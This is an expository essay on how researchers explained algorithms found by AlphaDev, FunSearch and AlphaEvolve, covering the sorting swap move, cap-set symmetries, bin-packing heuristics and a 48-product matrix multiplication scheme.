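AlphaDev's routines took 4% to 6% less time than the human ones, as measured with a processor counter on 100 machines. The table gives the lengths of different AlphaDev routines, because the researchers searched separately for short routines and fast ones. For VarSort5 the two aims conflicted, and in a sample of correct programs the longer ones tended to be faster. A modified version of AlphaDev also shortened the sorts for six, seven and eight numbers by three, two and one instructions, respectively.

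The search method may have mattered less than these results suggest. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried making random changes to programs, in the tradition of Massalin's superoptimizer. This did worse than AlphaDev from scratch, but when it started from a good known routine, it matched AlphaDev's instruction counts for sorting three, four and five numbers and used less computation.

### The swap move

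The standard network for sorting three numbers first puts two of them in order, giving B and C with B ≤ C. It then compares the remaining number, A, with C, and finally compares the smaller of those with B. Its smallest output is therefore min(A, B, C).

Because B ≤ C already holds, min(A, B, C) = min(A, B). Mankowitz and colleagues call the shortcut that uses this fact the AlphaDev swap move.

To see why a simpler formula saves an instruction, we need to look at the routine itself. Justine Tunney (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, lists the 18-instruction version and marks the line that AlphaDev's discovery makes unnecessary. The table follows the numbers 3, 2, 1 through this version, with registers P, Q, R and S.

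| Step | Instruction | P, Q, R, S with step 12 | P, Q, R, S without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | load the numbers into P, Q and R | 3, 2, 1, – | 3, 2, 1, – |
| 4 | copy Q into S | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 2 |
| 5 | compare R with Q | R is smaller | R is smaller |
| 6 | if R was smaller, copy R into S | 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 7 | if R was smaller, copy Q into R | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| 8 | copy P into Q | 3, 3, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 1 |
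| 9 | compare R with P | R is smaller | R is smaller |
| 10 | if R was smaller, copy R into Q | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 1 |
| 11 | if R was smaller, copy P into R | 3, 2, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| 12 | copy Q into P | 2, 2, 3, 1 | left out: 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| 13 | compare Q with S | Q is larger | Q is larger |
| 14 | if Q was at least S, copy S into P | 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 1 |
| 15 | if Q was smaller, copy S into Q | no change | no change |
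| 16–18 | store P, Q and R | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

After step 11, S holds B, Q holds min(A, C), and P still holds A. Step 12 copies min(A, C) into P. In this example, step 14 overwrites P straight away, so the copy is wasted.

If step 14 leaves P unchanged, then min(A, C) is smaller than B. This minimum can't be C, because C is at least B, so it must be A, which P already holds. For example, on the input 1, 3, 2, step 12 copies a 1 over a 1. Step 12 is unnecessary for every input, and leaving it out gives a 17-instruction routine.

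An ordinary compiler wouldn't find this because, as *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) points out, standard methods for removing copies don't reason about minimums and maximums. Step 12 often changes P, and seeing that the change never affects the result requires knowing that the earlier steps have sorted B and C.

### The copy move and the longer routines

The AlphaDev copy move appears in a network for sorting eight numbers. Part of that network takes four values A, B, C and D and returns

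- min(A, B, C, D)
- max(B, min(A, C, D))
- max(C, min(A, D))
- max(A, D)

AlphaDev's version replaces min(A, C, D) in the second line with min(A, C), which saves one instruction. The two expressions are equal exactly when D ≥ min(A, C). Mankowitz and colleagues write that one can show this always holds at that point in the network, but they don't give the argument. If the condition fails, the shortened version can lose a value. For example, if A, B, C, D are 3, 1, 4, 2, the original returns 1, 2, 4, 3, which later steps can still sort, but the shortened version returns 1, 3, 4, 3, which no longer contains the 2.

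VarSort4 differs more visibly from the code people had written. The human version checks the list's length and calls a separate network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's version also has a separate routine for two numbers, but for longer lists it always sorts the first three numbers first. If there is a fourth, a simplified four-number routine then puts it in its place, which is a step of insertion sort. If the sorted numbers are A ≤ B ≤ C and the new one is D, the result is min(A, D), max(A, min(B, D)), max(B, min(C, D)), max(C, D). Much of the saving comes from using the same three-number sorting code for lists of three and four numbers.

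Mankowitz and colleagues also had AlphaDev write a decoder for VarInt, a format that stores small whole numbers in few bytes. Each byte carries seven bits of the number, and its top bit indicates whether another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 172 and 2. A decoder must test the top bit of 172 and also remove it. AlphaDev's decoder does both by adding −128, which leaves 44 and sets a flag that records whether the top bit was there. The second byte then contributes 2 × 128 = 256, for a total of 300. The decoder has 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human-written one, and runs about three times as fast. The trick is easy to explain, but the decoder was tested on only 80 inputs, chosen to cover common uses, which does not prove that it is correct.

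There is less evidence for hashing, which turns a piece of data into a number that a program can use to find the data again. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reports that AlphaDev made a widely used hash function 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and that Google released the new version in its open-source library Abseil. It doesn't describe what changed or why the new version is faster. A complete test would also be harder for hashing than for sorting, because a hash function's quality depends on how rarely different inputs receive the same number.

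### From machine code to the C++ library

Tunney published her article five days after the announcement and complained mainly about presentation. She had translated the published pseudocode for the swap move into machine code and run it on 3, 1, 2. It returned 2, 1, 3. She then looked at the code DeepMind had contributed to LLVM, an open-source compiler project whose C++ library, libc++, includes a sorting function. She learned from a comment there that the published fragment works only if an earlier step has already put two of the numbers in order. The fragment is part of a three-number sort, and the calling code has to supply the missing swap.

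Tunney was right that the fragment isn't a complete sorting routine, although the main paper mentions the earlier comparison. But the missing swap doesn't explain the failure in her example, 3, 1, 2, because the last two numbers are already in order and swapping would have changed nothing. The failure probably comes from a difference in notation. In the supplement's definition, comparing p with q records whether p is smaller, while the machine instruction in Tunney's notation records whether q is smaller. Her translation therefore needs the second number to be larger than the third, and it sorts 3, 2, 1 correctly.

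The library version avoids this kind of confusion. The DeepMind team translated the machine code back into C++ by hand, and LLVM's source gave the fragment a name, "partially sorted swap", with a comment stating that y and z must already be in order. In words, the function takes x, y and z and does the following:

- Let t be the smaller of x and z, and put the larger one in z.
- If t is smaller than y, leave x and y as they are. Otherwise move y into x and t into y.

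An ordinary sorting network would copy t into x even when t is smaller than y. In that case t can't have come from z, which was at least y, so t already equals x and the copy can be skipped. This is the same argument for dropping step 12, but a reviewer can follow it here without knowing machine code.

The same function also explains most of the five-number sort. Tunney's translation contains three ordinary compare-and-swaps of four instructions each and three partially sorted swaps of seven each. Loading and storing take ten more, for a total of 43. The standard network needs 46, so the swap move saves one instruction in each of three places. Mankowitz and colleagues used this 43-instruction version in the library because it led to more efficient C++. They also found a 42-instruction version, but their paper doesn't explain where the extra saving comes from.

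*Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi's description of the change submitted to LLVM, states that reinforcement learning generated the routines. LLVM's maintainers reviewed the code like any other contribution. The routines sorted short lists much faster. On an Intel Skylake processor, sorting five 32-bit integers took 1.98 nanoseconds instead of 6.79. For lists of about 262,000 numbers, the gain was at most 2.8% on the three processors tested, and sorting floating-point numbers took 1.2% longer on Skylake.

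Little of this speed came from AlphaDev's new idea. The four-number sort contains no swap move and is no shorter than the standard network, yet on Skylake it took 64% less time than the code it replaced. The old code used jumps, which are slow when the processor guesses wrongly where to go next. The new code uses conditional copies, as did the human-written sorting networks that served as the paper's benchmark. Tunney found that her sorting program ran 7% faster when she replaced the small routines with plain insertion sort on short pieces.

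In January 2025, LLVM's source still sorted three numbers with a compare-and-swap followed by a partially sorted swap. By then, the function for the partially sorted swap also returned a value, which the calling code stores as "swapped". The value is false only if z was smaller than x and t was smaller than y. These can't both happen when y ≤ z, so the function always returns true, even if the numbers were already in order. This doesn't affect the sorting, but noticing it requires understanding why the swap move works.

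### Is 17 the smallest possible number?

Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. They had searched about 10³² programs in just over three days, using rules to skip hopeless ones. Seven weeks after publication, the independent researcher Cassio Neri produced two counterexamples by hand. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) gives a 14-instruction routine with a loop and a 15-instruction routine with no loops or branches.

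The 15-instruction routine makes all three comparisons, combines the answers into a single index, and looks up where each number belongs in a small table, without swapping anything. Three yes-or-no answers allow eight combinations, but two are contradictory (for example, a below b, b below c, and c below a), and the table marks those as unused. *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a report by the software company mimicry, describes a similar method that needs 14 instructions for numbers that can't be negative. Both routines are counterexamples to the claim as written, but not to the claim the researchers probably meant, because they use instructions outside the small set AlphaDev used for sorting.

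Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions. It ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine, depending on the compiler and processor. He doesn't claim to have invented it, and thinks others have very likely written it before.

Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack, computer scientists at Saarland University, searched exhaustively for a routine shorter than AlphaDev's 17 instructions. They left out the six loads and stores, which reduced AlphaDev's routine to 11 instructions, and built programs from copies, comparisons and two kinds of conditional copy. Their search discarded any program that behaved like one it had already seen. They found no shorter routine and 5,602 of the same length. An off-the-shelf constraint solver also found 5,602.

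Most of these routines are near-copies of each other. Ignoring the order of the instructions and the choice of registers leaves only 23 combinations of instructions. Even so, in a test on random triples, the slowest routine took 10.9 milliseconds and the fastest took 5.8. AlphaDev's routine took 6.7 and ranked 1,494th among about 5,600 entries, behind an ordinary C++ version by Ullrich and Hack that took 6.6. Inside a complete quicksort program, most of these differences shrank to a few per cent.

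The total of 5,602 is probably too high, because Ullrich and Hack tested each program only on the six orders of three different numbers, which they argued was enough. If step 14 of AlphaDev's routine is changed to copy S into P only when Q is strictly larger than S, the routine still passes all six tests, because Q and S are never equal at that point when the three numbers are different. But the altered routine turns 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. It would fail AlphaDev's 13 test cases, which include ties. The proof that no shorter routine exists is not affected, because any routine that sorts every input must also pass the six tests.

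Ullrich and Hack used two weeks of computer time to show that 19 instructions aren't enough to sort four numbers. The standard network uses 20, so AlphaDev couldn't have shortened it, at least with this instruction set and, judging by the size they give for the search space, one spare register. Their partial search found over two million routines of length 20. The enumeration establishes these minimum lengths but doesn't explain them, or why the trick that works for three numbers doesn't help with four.

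### How far the explanation goes

The swap move has been explained at all four levels. The 13 test cases check the routine, the library function describes it, and the saving can be derived from B ≤ C, which a person could have noticed at any time. The move also generalises. Ullrich and Hack searched for routines that use the processor's minimum and maximum instructions instead of conditional copies. The best one for three numbers has eight instructions, where the standard network has nine, and it uses the same shortcut by computing the smallest number as min(a, min(b, c)). All of this happened quickly, and the discoverers did much of it themselves before publishing.

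People could explain the sorting routine mainly because it closely resembled one written by humans. Programmers already knew what each group of four instructions in the old routine was for, and the new one differed by a single copy instruction, so they only had to explain that difference. The routine's small size also helped, because it made complete testing possible and let Tunney print the whole routine and point to the line that could be removed. But size can't be the main reason, since AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme is also short and came without an explanation. In 2022, there was no similar 48-product scheme to compare it with.

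## Late 2023: FunSearch's programs for cap sets and bin packing

In December 2023, DeepMind announced FunSearch, a system that outputs short Python programs. Computer searches for mathematical objects usually return the object itself, such as a long list of points, but FunSearch returns a program that builds the list. In DeepMind's announcement, *FunSearch*, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) argued that researchers can see from such a program how a solution is constructed, and that short programs are easier to understand. People did get a new idea from reading one of FunSearch's programs. Another has only three lines of arithmetic, but specialists had to run experiments to find out what it did.

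### Evolving one function

The user first writes a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function. For problems that ask for a large set, the missing function computes a priority for each candidate. The skeleton goes through the candidates in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't break the rules. This guarantees a valid set, so the search only has to find a function that puts the candidates in a good order.

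In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe how the search improves this function. The search starts with a trivial version, such as one that gives every candidate a priority of 0. At each step, the system picks two earlier versions, labels the weaker "version 0" and the stronger "version 1", and has a language model write "version 2". The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and records a score, such as the size of the resulting set. The system discards programs that crash, run too long or give invalid results.

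FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of programs so that one mediocre idea can't take over the search. Every four hours, it empties the five populations whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving population. When it picks programs to show the language model, it favours those with high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter ones.

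The language model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 trained on code. The researchers didn't train it further for these problems, and they believe it made little use of the problem's context. They drew about a million samples from it. The model still mattered. When they replaced it with random edits to the code and searched for a set of 3,003 vectors, the best result after 50 million programs was still 240 vectors short.

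### 512 points in eight dimensions

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set, a set of points that contains no line. The points lie in an n-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different.

In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap sets have four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding any of the other five points to this set would complete a line. For example, (2,2) lies on a line with (0,0) and (1,1).

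FunSearch's skeleton finds this set even with the trivial starting function, which gives every point the same priority. The skeleton then goes through the points in dictionary order. It accepts (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2) because it would complete a line, accepts (1,0) and (1,1), and skips the rest. In n dimensions it accepts the 2ⁿ points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, which makes 256 points in eight dimensions.

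The maximum size of a cap set is known only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. FunSearch matched the best known sizes in three to seven dimensions. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. The set is easy to check. Any two points lie on exactly one line, so it is enough to confirm, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point on their line is not in the set.

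A reader can't tell from the program alone which points are in the set, because the skeleton skips many points with high priority. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore looked at the points as well as the code. The first 128 points the skeleton added contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four non-zero coordinates, and the last 128 had exactly five.

There are 256 points without zeros, so the set contains exactly half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the code, which repeatedly tests whether a coordinate equals its mirror image. With the coordinates numbered from 0 to 7, it compares 1 with 7, 2 with 6, and 3 with 5. The researchers found that the set contains exactly the points where at least two of these three pairs match.

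The researchers then used the same idea to describe the other 384 points, which gave a short construction made of four groups of 128. A reader can rebuild the whole set from it, but only by copying 32 lists of coordinate positions that the paper doesn't explain. The construction resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set in six dimensions. Both combine half of the points without zeros with points whose non-zero coordinates lie in certain positions. This suggests that the two sets have a common cause. The 512-point set has been checked and described, but the paper doesn't derive it, identify a common cause or extend the pattern to higher dimensions.

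### A symmetry found by reading code

Mathematicians also study how fast the largest cap sets grow with the number of dimensions. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has cₙ points, the *capacity* is the limit that the nth root of cₙ approaches from below. The 0-and-1 construction shows that the capacity is at least 2, and a theorem from 2017 shows that it is at most 2.756. The 512-point set doesn't improve the lower bound, because the eighth root of 512 is about 2.181, and the 112-point cap set in six dimensions already gives about 2.196. The best lower bounds come from cap sets in very high dimensions, which people build by combining smaller ones.

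An *admissible set* is a plan for combining them. It consists of vectors of length n with entries 0, 1 and 2, each with the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have their non-zero entries in the same positions. In addition, for any three of the vectors, there must be a position where their entries are 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order. A small example with n = 3 and w = 1 is

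(0,0,2), (0,2,0), (2,0,0).

A full-size admissible set has one vector for every way to choose w positions out of n. The example is full-size, since there are three ways to choose one position out of three.

FunSearch found a program that builds a full-size set for n = 12 and w = 7, which has 792 vectors. This raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. While trying to understand the program, the researchers noticed some regularities in its code. They also ran FunSearch again, starting from this program, with a score that rewarded clarity. This score slightly penalised a program for each vector that the skeleton had to reject even though the program had ranked it above a member of the set. A program with no penalty would describe the set without help from the skeleton.

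The resulting program was longer, but its structure was easier to see. It goes through the twelve entries of a vector, numbered 0 to 11, and compares each one only with the entries four and eight places earlier, wrapping around to the end when it passes the start. The entries therefore fall into four groups: {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. Apart from looking up entries, the code uses an entry's position only to determine its group, so rotating the three entries within a group doesn't change the vector's priority.

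The priorities were symmetric, but the set could still have lacked this symmetry, since the skeleton might accept a vector and reject a rotated copy. The researchers checked and found that the set was symmetric too. The small example above is also symmetric, since rotating the entries of any of its vectors gives another vector in the set.

The researchers guessed that other large admissible sets might have this symmetry and rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric ones. A triple of entries can take 27 values, but only seven types of triple, up to rotation, are usable. For vectors of length 24, the search then chooses one type for each of the eight triples, which reduces the options from about 282 billion vectors to 7⁸, or about 5.8 million, combinations of types. They also proved that expanding a suitable choice of types always gives an admissible set.

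| Source | n, w | Vectors in the set | Full size | Lower bound on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edel, 2004 | 10, 5 | 252 | 252 | 2.2173 |
| Tyrrell, 2022 | 11, 7 | 330 | 330 | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch | 12, 7 | 792 | 792 | 2.2184 |
| FunSearch with symmetry | 15, 10 | 3,003 | 3,003 | 2.2194 |
| FunSearch with symmetry | 21, 15 | 43,596 | 54,264 | 2.2200 |
| FunSearch with symmetry | 24, 17 | 237,984 | 346,104 | 2.2202 |

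The increase in the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2202 is the largest in 20 years, though it is still far below the upper bound of 2.756. Most of the increase came after people had read the program. FunSearch didn't find the full-size set for n = 15 without the symmetry, and a SAT solver running 1,024 searches in parallel failed even at n = 12. The researchers don't report giving the solver the same symmetry, so it is unclear how much FunSearch still contributed once people knew what to look for.

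In terms of the four levels, people have generalised this result without deriving it. The symmetry led to new and larger sets, but nobody showed why symmetric sets of this size should exist. The later sets also came from new programs, which the paper prints without explaining. The program for n = 24 mixes square roots with powers of 0.02 and 0.95.

The pattern in the first program wasn't pure luck. The researchers estimate that fewer than 1% of full-size sets for n = 12 and w = 7 are symmetric, yet FunSearch found a full-size set in three of five runs, and all three sets were symmetric. They suggest that FunSearch tends to find symmetric sets because these take less code to specify, and because language models learn from code written by people. This explanation is plausible and supports the idea that searching for programs helps understanding. But the researchers learned most from a program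 that was longer than the original, so brevity alone doesn't make a program clear.

Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told DeepMind that FunSearch's solutions are conceptually much richer than lists of numbers, and said, "When I study them, I learn something." He knows the problem well, having helped prove the upper bound of 2.756, but he also co-authored the FunSearch paper. The symmetry is better evidence than his remark because anyone can check the sets it led to.

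The paper explains less about its other records. Several concern how many messages one can send over a noisy channel without risk of confusion. One program improved a bound from 748 to 754. Another, only a few lines long, matched the best known results for five sizes, and the researchers left other mathematicians to work out why.

### Rules for packing bins

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch on bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next is known. Google later used a rule found by AlphaEvolve for a similar problem, assigning jobs to machines in a data centre.

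For bin packing, people normally use simple heuristics. First fit puts an item in the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it in the bin where it leaves the least space. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores every bin with enough room. The item goes into the bin with the highest score.

The researchers evolved separate heuristics for two kinds of data. In the first, item sizes are spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins hold 150. In the second, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve centred here at about 40, and bins hold 100. The table shows how many more bins each heuristic used than a theoretical minimum, which usually can't be achieved when items arrive one at a time.

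| Data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even spread, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

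These figures come from samples and don't prove that the heuristics always do better. The researchers' explanation is that several of the heuristics use the tightest bin only if the item fills it almost completely, and otherwise choose a bin that will have more space left. This avoids small gaps that nothing will ever fill.

Suppose one bin has 60 units left, another has 100, and an item of size 45 arrives. Best fit puts the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of 15 that is wasted if no item is smaller than 20. The FunSearch heuristic puts it in the second bin, leaving 55 units for a later item.

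### Two researchers take the heuristics apart

Almost two years later, Herrmann and Pallez, two computer scientists in France, examined the heuristics line by line in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025). They accept that the programs are readable but doubt that reading them is enough to understand them. Their stricter test is whether a user can correctly and efficiently predict a method's results. By October 2025, 744 papers had cited the FunSearch paper and 91 of those mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the ideas in its heuristics.

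The best heuristic for evenly spread sizes is a list of eleven cases. It gives a bin a score between 1 and 4 if the item would leave at most 7 units, with tighter fits scoring higher. It gives between 0.9 and 0.98 for gaps from 8 to 21, and 0.99 for anything larger. An empty bin is always available and always leaves at least 50 units, so it scores 0.99 and beats every bin in the middle range. The heuristic therefore never leaves a gap of 8 to 21 units, and one can delete five of the eleven cases without changing what it does. In words, the rule is:

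- If the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
- Otherwise, use the first bin in which it would leave more than 21 units.

On 1,000 test cases with 500 items each, this heuristic used about 2% fewer bins than best fit. Herrmann and Pallez trace the gain to two conditions. First, small items are rare or absent, so a bin with less than 20 units left is effectively closed, and it is better to close bins only when little space is wasted. Second, many items arrive, which matters because a bin left open is useful only if a suitable item arrives later. With fewer than about 90 items, the heuristic did worse than best fit on average. The need for many items also explains why FunSearch's lead over best fit in the table grows from 0.5 percentage points with 120 items to 2.5 with 1,000.

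Knowing the rule also makes it possible to construct cases where it fails badly. If every item has size 65, two fit into each bin with 20 units to spare, and best fit packs them that way. FunSearch's heuristic will not leave a gap of 20, so it opens a new bin for every item and uses twice as many bins.

The best heuristic for Weibull data is much shorter and much harder to understand. For an item of size s and a bin with b units left, where c is the most space left in any bin, it computes

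(b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.

The heuristic then makes each bin's score negative unless the item fits exactly. If it stopped there, it would be easy to explain, since it would use a bin that fits exactly if there is one and otherwise nearly always open a new bin. But the last line subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Whether a bin gets the item therefore depends partly on the previous bin's score, which has no obvious connection with how well the item fits.

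Herrmann and Pallez gave up on reading the code at this point and studied the heuristic's behaviour. They ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with that of worst fit, which puts each item in the emptiest bin already in use. When both heuristics reused a bin, they mostly chose the same one. But FunSearch's heuristic often opened a new bin where worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. So it roughly follows the rule for evenly spread sizes, except that it uses exact fits instead of tight ones and worst fit instead of first fit. The threshold of about 20 does not appear in the code, and even this summary differs noticeably from what the program does. Herrmann and Pallez say they needed several rounds of experiments, some unsuccessful, and would have had to do the same for a black box.

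They then wrote a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

- If the item would leave at most a units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
- Otherwise, choose among the bins in which it would leave at least b units, using first fit, best fit or worst fit.
- If there is no such bin, open a new one.

With a = 5, b = 24 and first fit, the simple rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic on evenly spread sizes. With a = 1, b = 21 and worst fit, it used 0.12% fewer on the Weibull data. The 0.12% difference is too small to mean much, because Herrmann and Pallez picked the values of a and b that did best on each kind of data. But the simple rule is at least as good as FunSearch's heuristic, and they could tune it in minutes on a laptop.

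Herrmann and Pallez also tried other ranges of item sizes and bin capacities. FunSearch's heuristics didn't transfer well, and on one Weibull distribution with larger items the second heuristic did so badly that its results didn't fit on the chart. The simple rule beat all the others, but it had an advantage because Herrmann and Pallez chose new values of a and b each time. They acknowledge that with fixed values it would be just as specialised. The comparison shows that their rule is easy to adapt, whereas nobody could tell from the formula for the Weibull data what to change. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Kevin Sim and colleagues, who found that many heuristics evolved with language models work poorly outside a narrow range of cases.

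Herrmann and Pallez go further and argue that the heuristics aren't evidence of mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on these distributions, so FunSearch beat general-purpose rules at a task for which nobody had published a specialised one. This seems a fair criticism of the claim to have solved an established open problem. Their suggestion that the heuristics contributed no insight is less convincing, because the simple rule uses the main idea already stated in the FunSearch paper, which is to avoid gaps too small to fill. Herrmann and Pallez admit that already knowing something better than best fit existed may have helped them.

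### Programs for other problems

Ellenberg later worked on a version of FunSearch that mathematicians can run cheaply. In *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*, Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) tested it with seven language models on three problems. On cap sets in eight dimensions, none of the 56 short runs found more than 448 points, although some of the models may have seen the 512-point program in their training data. Pairing each point of the 112-point cap set in six dimensions with each point of the four-point set in two dimensions also gives 448 points.

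Another problem given to FunSearch was to choose as many points as possible from an n×n grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Three evenly spaced points on a line also count as an isosceles triangle. FunSearch's programs almost always gave high priority to points near the edge of the grid. Ellenberg and colleagues hadn't expected this but could explain it afterwards. A triangle is isosceles when a certain quadratic expression in the differences between its points' coordinates equals zero. When the differences are large, the expression can take many values and is less likely to be exactly zero. Points near the edge tend to be far apart, so choosing them helps avoid isosceles triangles.

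They call this "obvious once observed". A person could have made the argument without a computer, so it counts as a derivation of the general strategy, though not of any particular set. It also suggests ranking points by their distance from the centre, a rule that anyone can write by hand. This rule did better than a random order, but even on much larger grids it did slightly worse than a program evolved on a 9×9 grid, so the program may also have used something else.

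To find out, the researchers joined opposite edges of the grid, which turns it into a torus, the surface of a ring. A torus has no edge, so the known strategy is useless there. Programs evolved on small grids lost most, but not all, of their advantage over a random order on larger ones. One such program's priorities were highest around the middle of the grid. On a torus every point is like every other, so the location itself can't matter, and Ellenberg and colleagues write that they aren't sure what does.

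## 2025 to 2026: AlphaEvolve's 48-product scheme for 4×4 matrices

In May 2025, DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which had found a scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 products. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme, it isn't limited to arithmetic modulo 2. DeepMind presented the scheme as a bare table of coefficients, which were complex numbers (numbers involving i, the square root of −1). By June 2025, three mathematicians in France had rewritten it without complex numbers, and they have since shown how to rebuild all 48 terms from two of them. Later papers describe the scheme in increasing detail but don't explain why 48 products are enough.

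### A program that searches for schemes

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop as FunSearch, in which a language model proposes changes, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs guide later steps. The main difference is that AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models, can edit the user's whole program, not just one function inside a fixed skeleton. According to *ResearchEVO* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve keeps its collection of programs varied with MAP-Elites, which stores the best program of each of many kinds instead of only the best overall.

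DeepMind's researchers gave AlphaEvolve a numerical optimiser to edit, a program that searches for matrix multiplication schemes. The optimiser starts with random coefficients for a chosen number of product terms, then repeatedly adjusts all of them to bring the sum of the terms' tables closer to the table for matrix multiplication. AlphaTensor instead chose one complete term at a time. The evaluator ran each edited optimiser and rewarded it for finding correct schemes with fewer terms. Because the optimiser returns approximate numbers, the evaluator rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers before testing whether the scheme was exactly right.

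The search therefore produced two outputs. The first is the source code of an improved optimiser, which a programmer can read. Among other things, AlphaEvolve added random noise to the adjustments and a penalty for coefficients far from whole or half numbers. It is easy to see why these changes might help, since noise can free a stuck search and the penalty pushes coefficients towards values they can be rounded to.

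The other output is the table of coefficients that the optimiser found, and reading the optimiser doesn't explain it. The number of terms is a setting, so the same code can look for schemes with 47 terms or 50, and nothing in it indicates which of these exist. Any regularity in the code only describes how the optimiser searches. FunSearch's cap-set program, by contrast, built the set point by point, so a regularity in the code could show up as a regularity in the set, which is how people found the symmetry of the admissible sets.

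### Older ways to reach 48

The number 48 was not new in itself. In 1968, Shmuel Winograd had published a trick that also multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 products. It rests on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

Here x₁ and x₂ come from a row of the first matrix, and y₁ and y₂ come from a column of the second. The left side has two multiplications and the right side has three, but two of those three can be reused. The product x₁x₂ depends only on the row, so it can be used for every entry in that row of the answer. Likewise, y₁y₂ can be used for every entry in a column.

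A 4×4 matrix has four numbers in each row, so the identity applies twice for each of the 16 entries of the answer. That takes 32 products. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two correction products, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

The trick fails for blocks because multiplying out (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) gives y₂x₂ where the answer needs x₂y₂. These are equal for numbers but generally not for matrices. The trick therefore can't be repeated inside each block, so it saves multiplications only once and the exponent stays at 3. AlphaEvolve's scheme keeps the factors in order, so it works on blocks. Applied five times over, it needs 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications for 1,024×1,024 matrices, compared with 282 million for Strassen's method.

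AlphaEvolve wasn't the first to reach 48 in this stronger sense either. Dumas and colleagues point out in a footnote that Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024. He also used complex coefficients and a numerical search, based on the standard least-squares method, but no language model. Zhao and colleagues overlook Kaporin when they credit AlphaEvolve with the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in 56 years.

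### Forty-eight terms from two

Dumas and colleagues start their analysis from the scheme's symmetries. They list a group of 64 symmetries, compared with 36 for Strassen's scheme, and caution that for most such groups nobody has proved the list complete.

In 32 of the terms, all three coefficient matrices have rank 1, meaning every row is a multiple of a single row. In the other 16, all three have rank 2. Changes of coordinates preserve rank, so no symmetry can turn a term of one kind into a term of the other. Any attempt to rebuild the scheme from symmetries must therefore start from at least two terms, one of each kind.

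Two terms, one of rank 1 and one of rank 2, are enough to generate all 48. Dumas and colleagues use 32 of the 64 symmetries, which form a group of their own. Applying these 32 symmetries to any rank-1 term produces all the rank-1 terms, and applying them to any rank-2 term produces all the rank-2 terms. Each of these two sets is called an orbit, and one contains 32 terms and the other 16.

The 32 symmetries can be built from four of them, called generators and written a, b, c and d. Each generator is a set of three 4×4 matrices that specifies one change of coordinates. For example, b reverses the order of the rows in a term's first matrix, changes the signs in that matrix's third column, and makes matching changes to the term's other two matrices.

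To rebuild the scheme:

- Form the combinations aⁱcʲbᵏdˡ, where i runs from 0 to 3 and j, k and l are each 0 or 1. The relations between the generators ensure that these 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations are the whole group.
- Apply all 32 to the rank-1 seed, which gives 32 different terms.
- Apply all 32 to the rank-2 seed. This gives 16 terms, each of them twice, so keep one copy of each.

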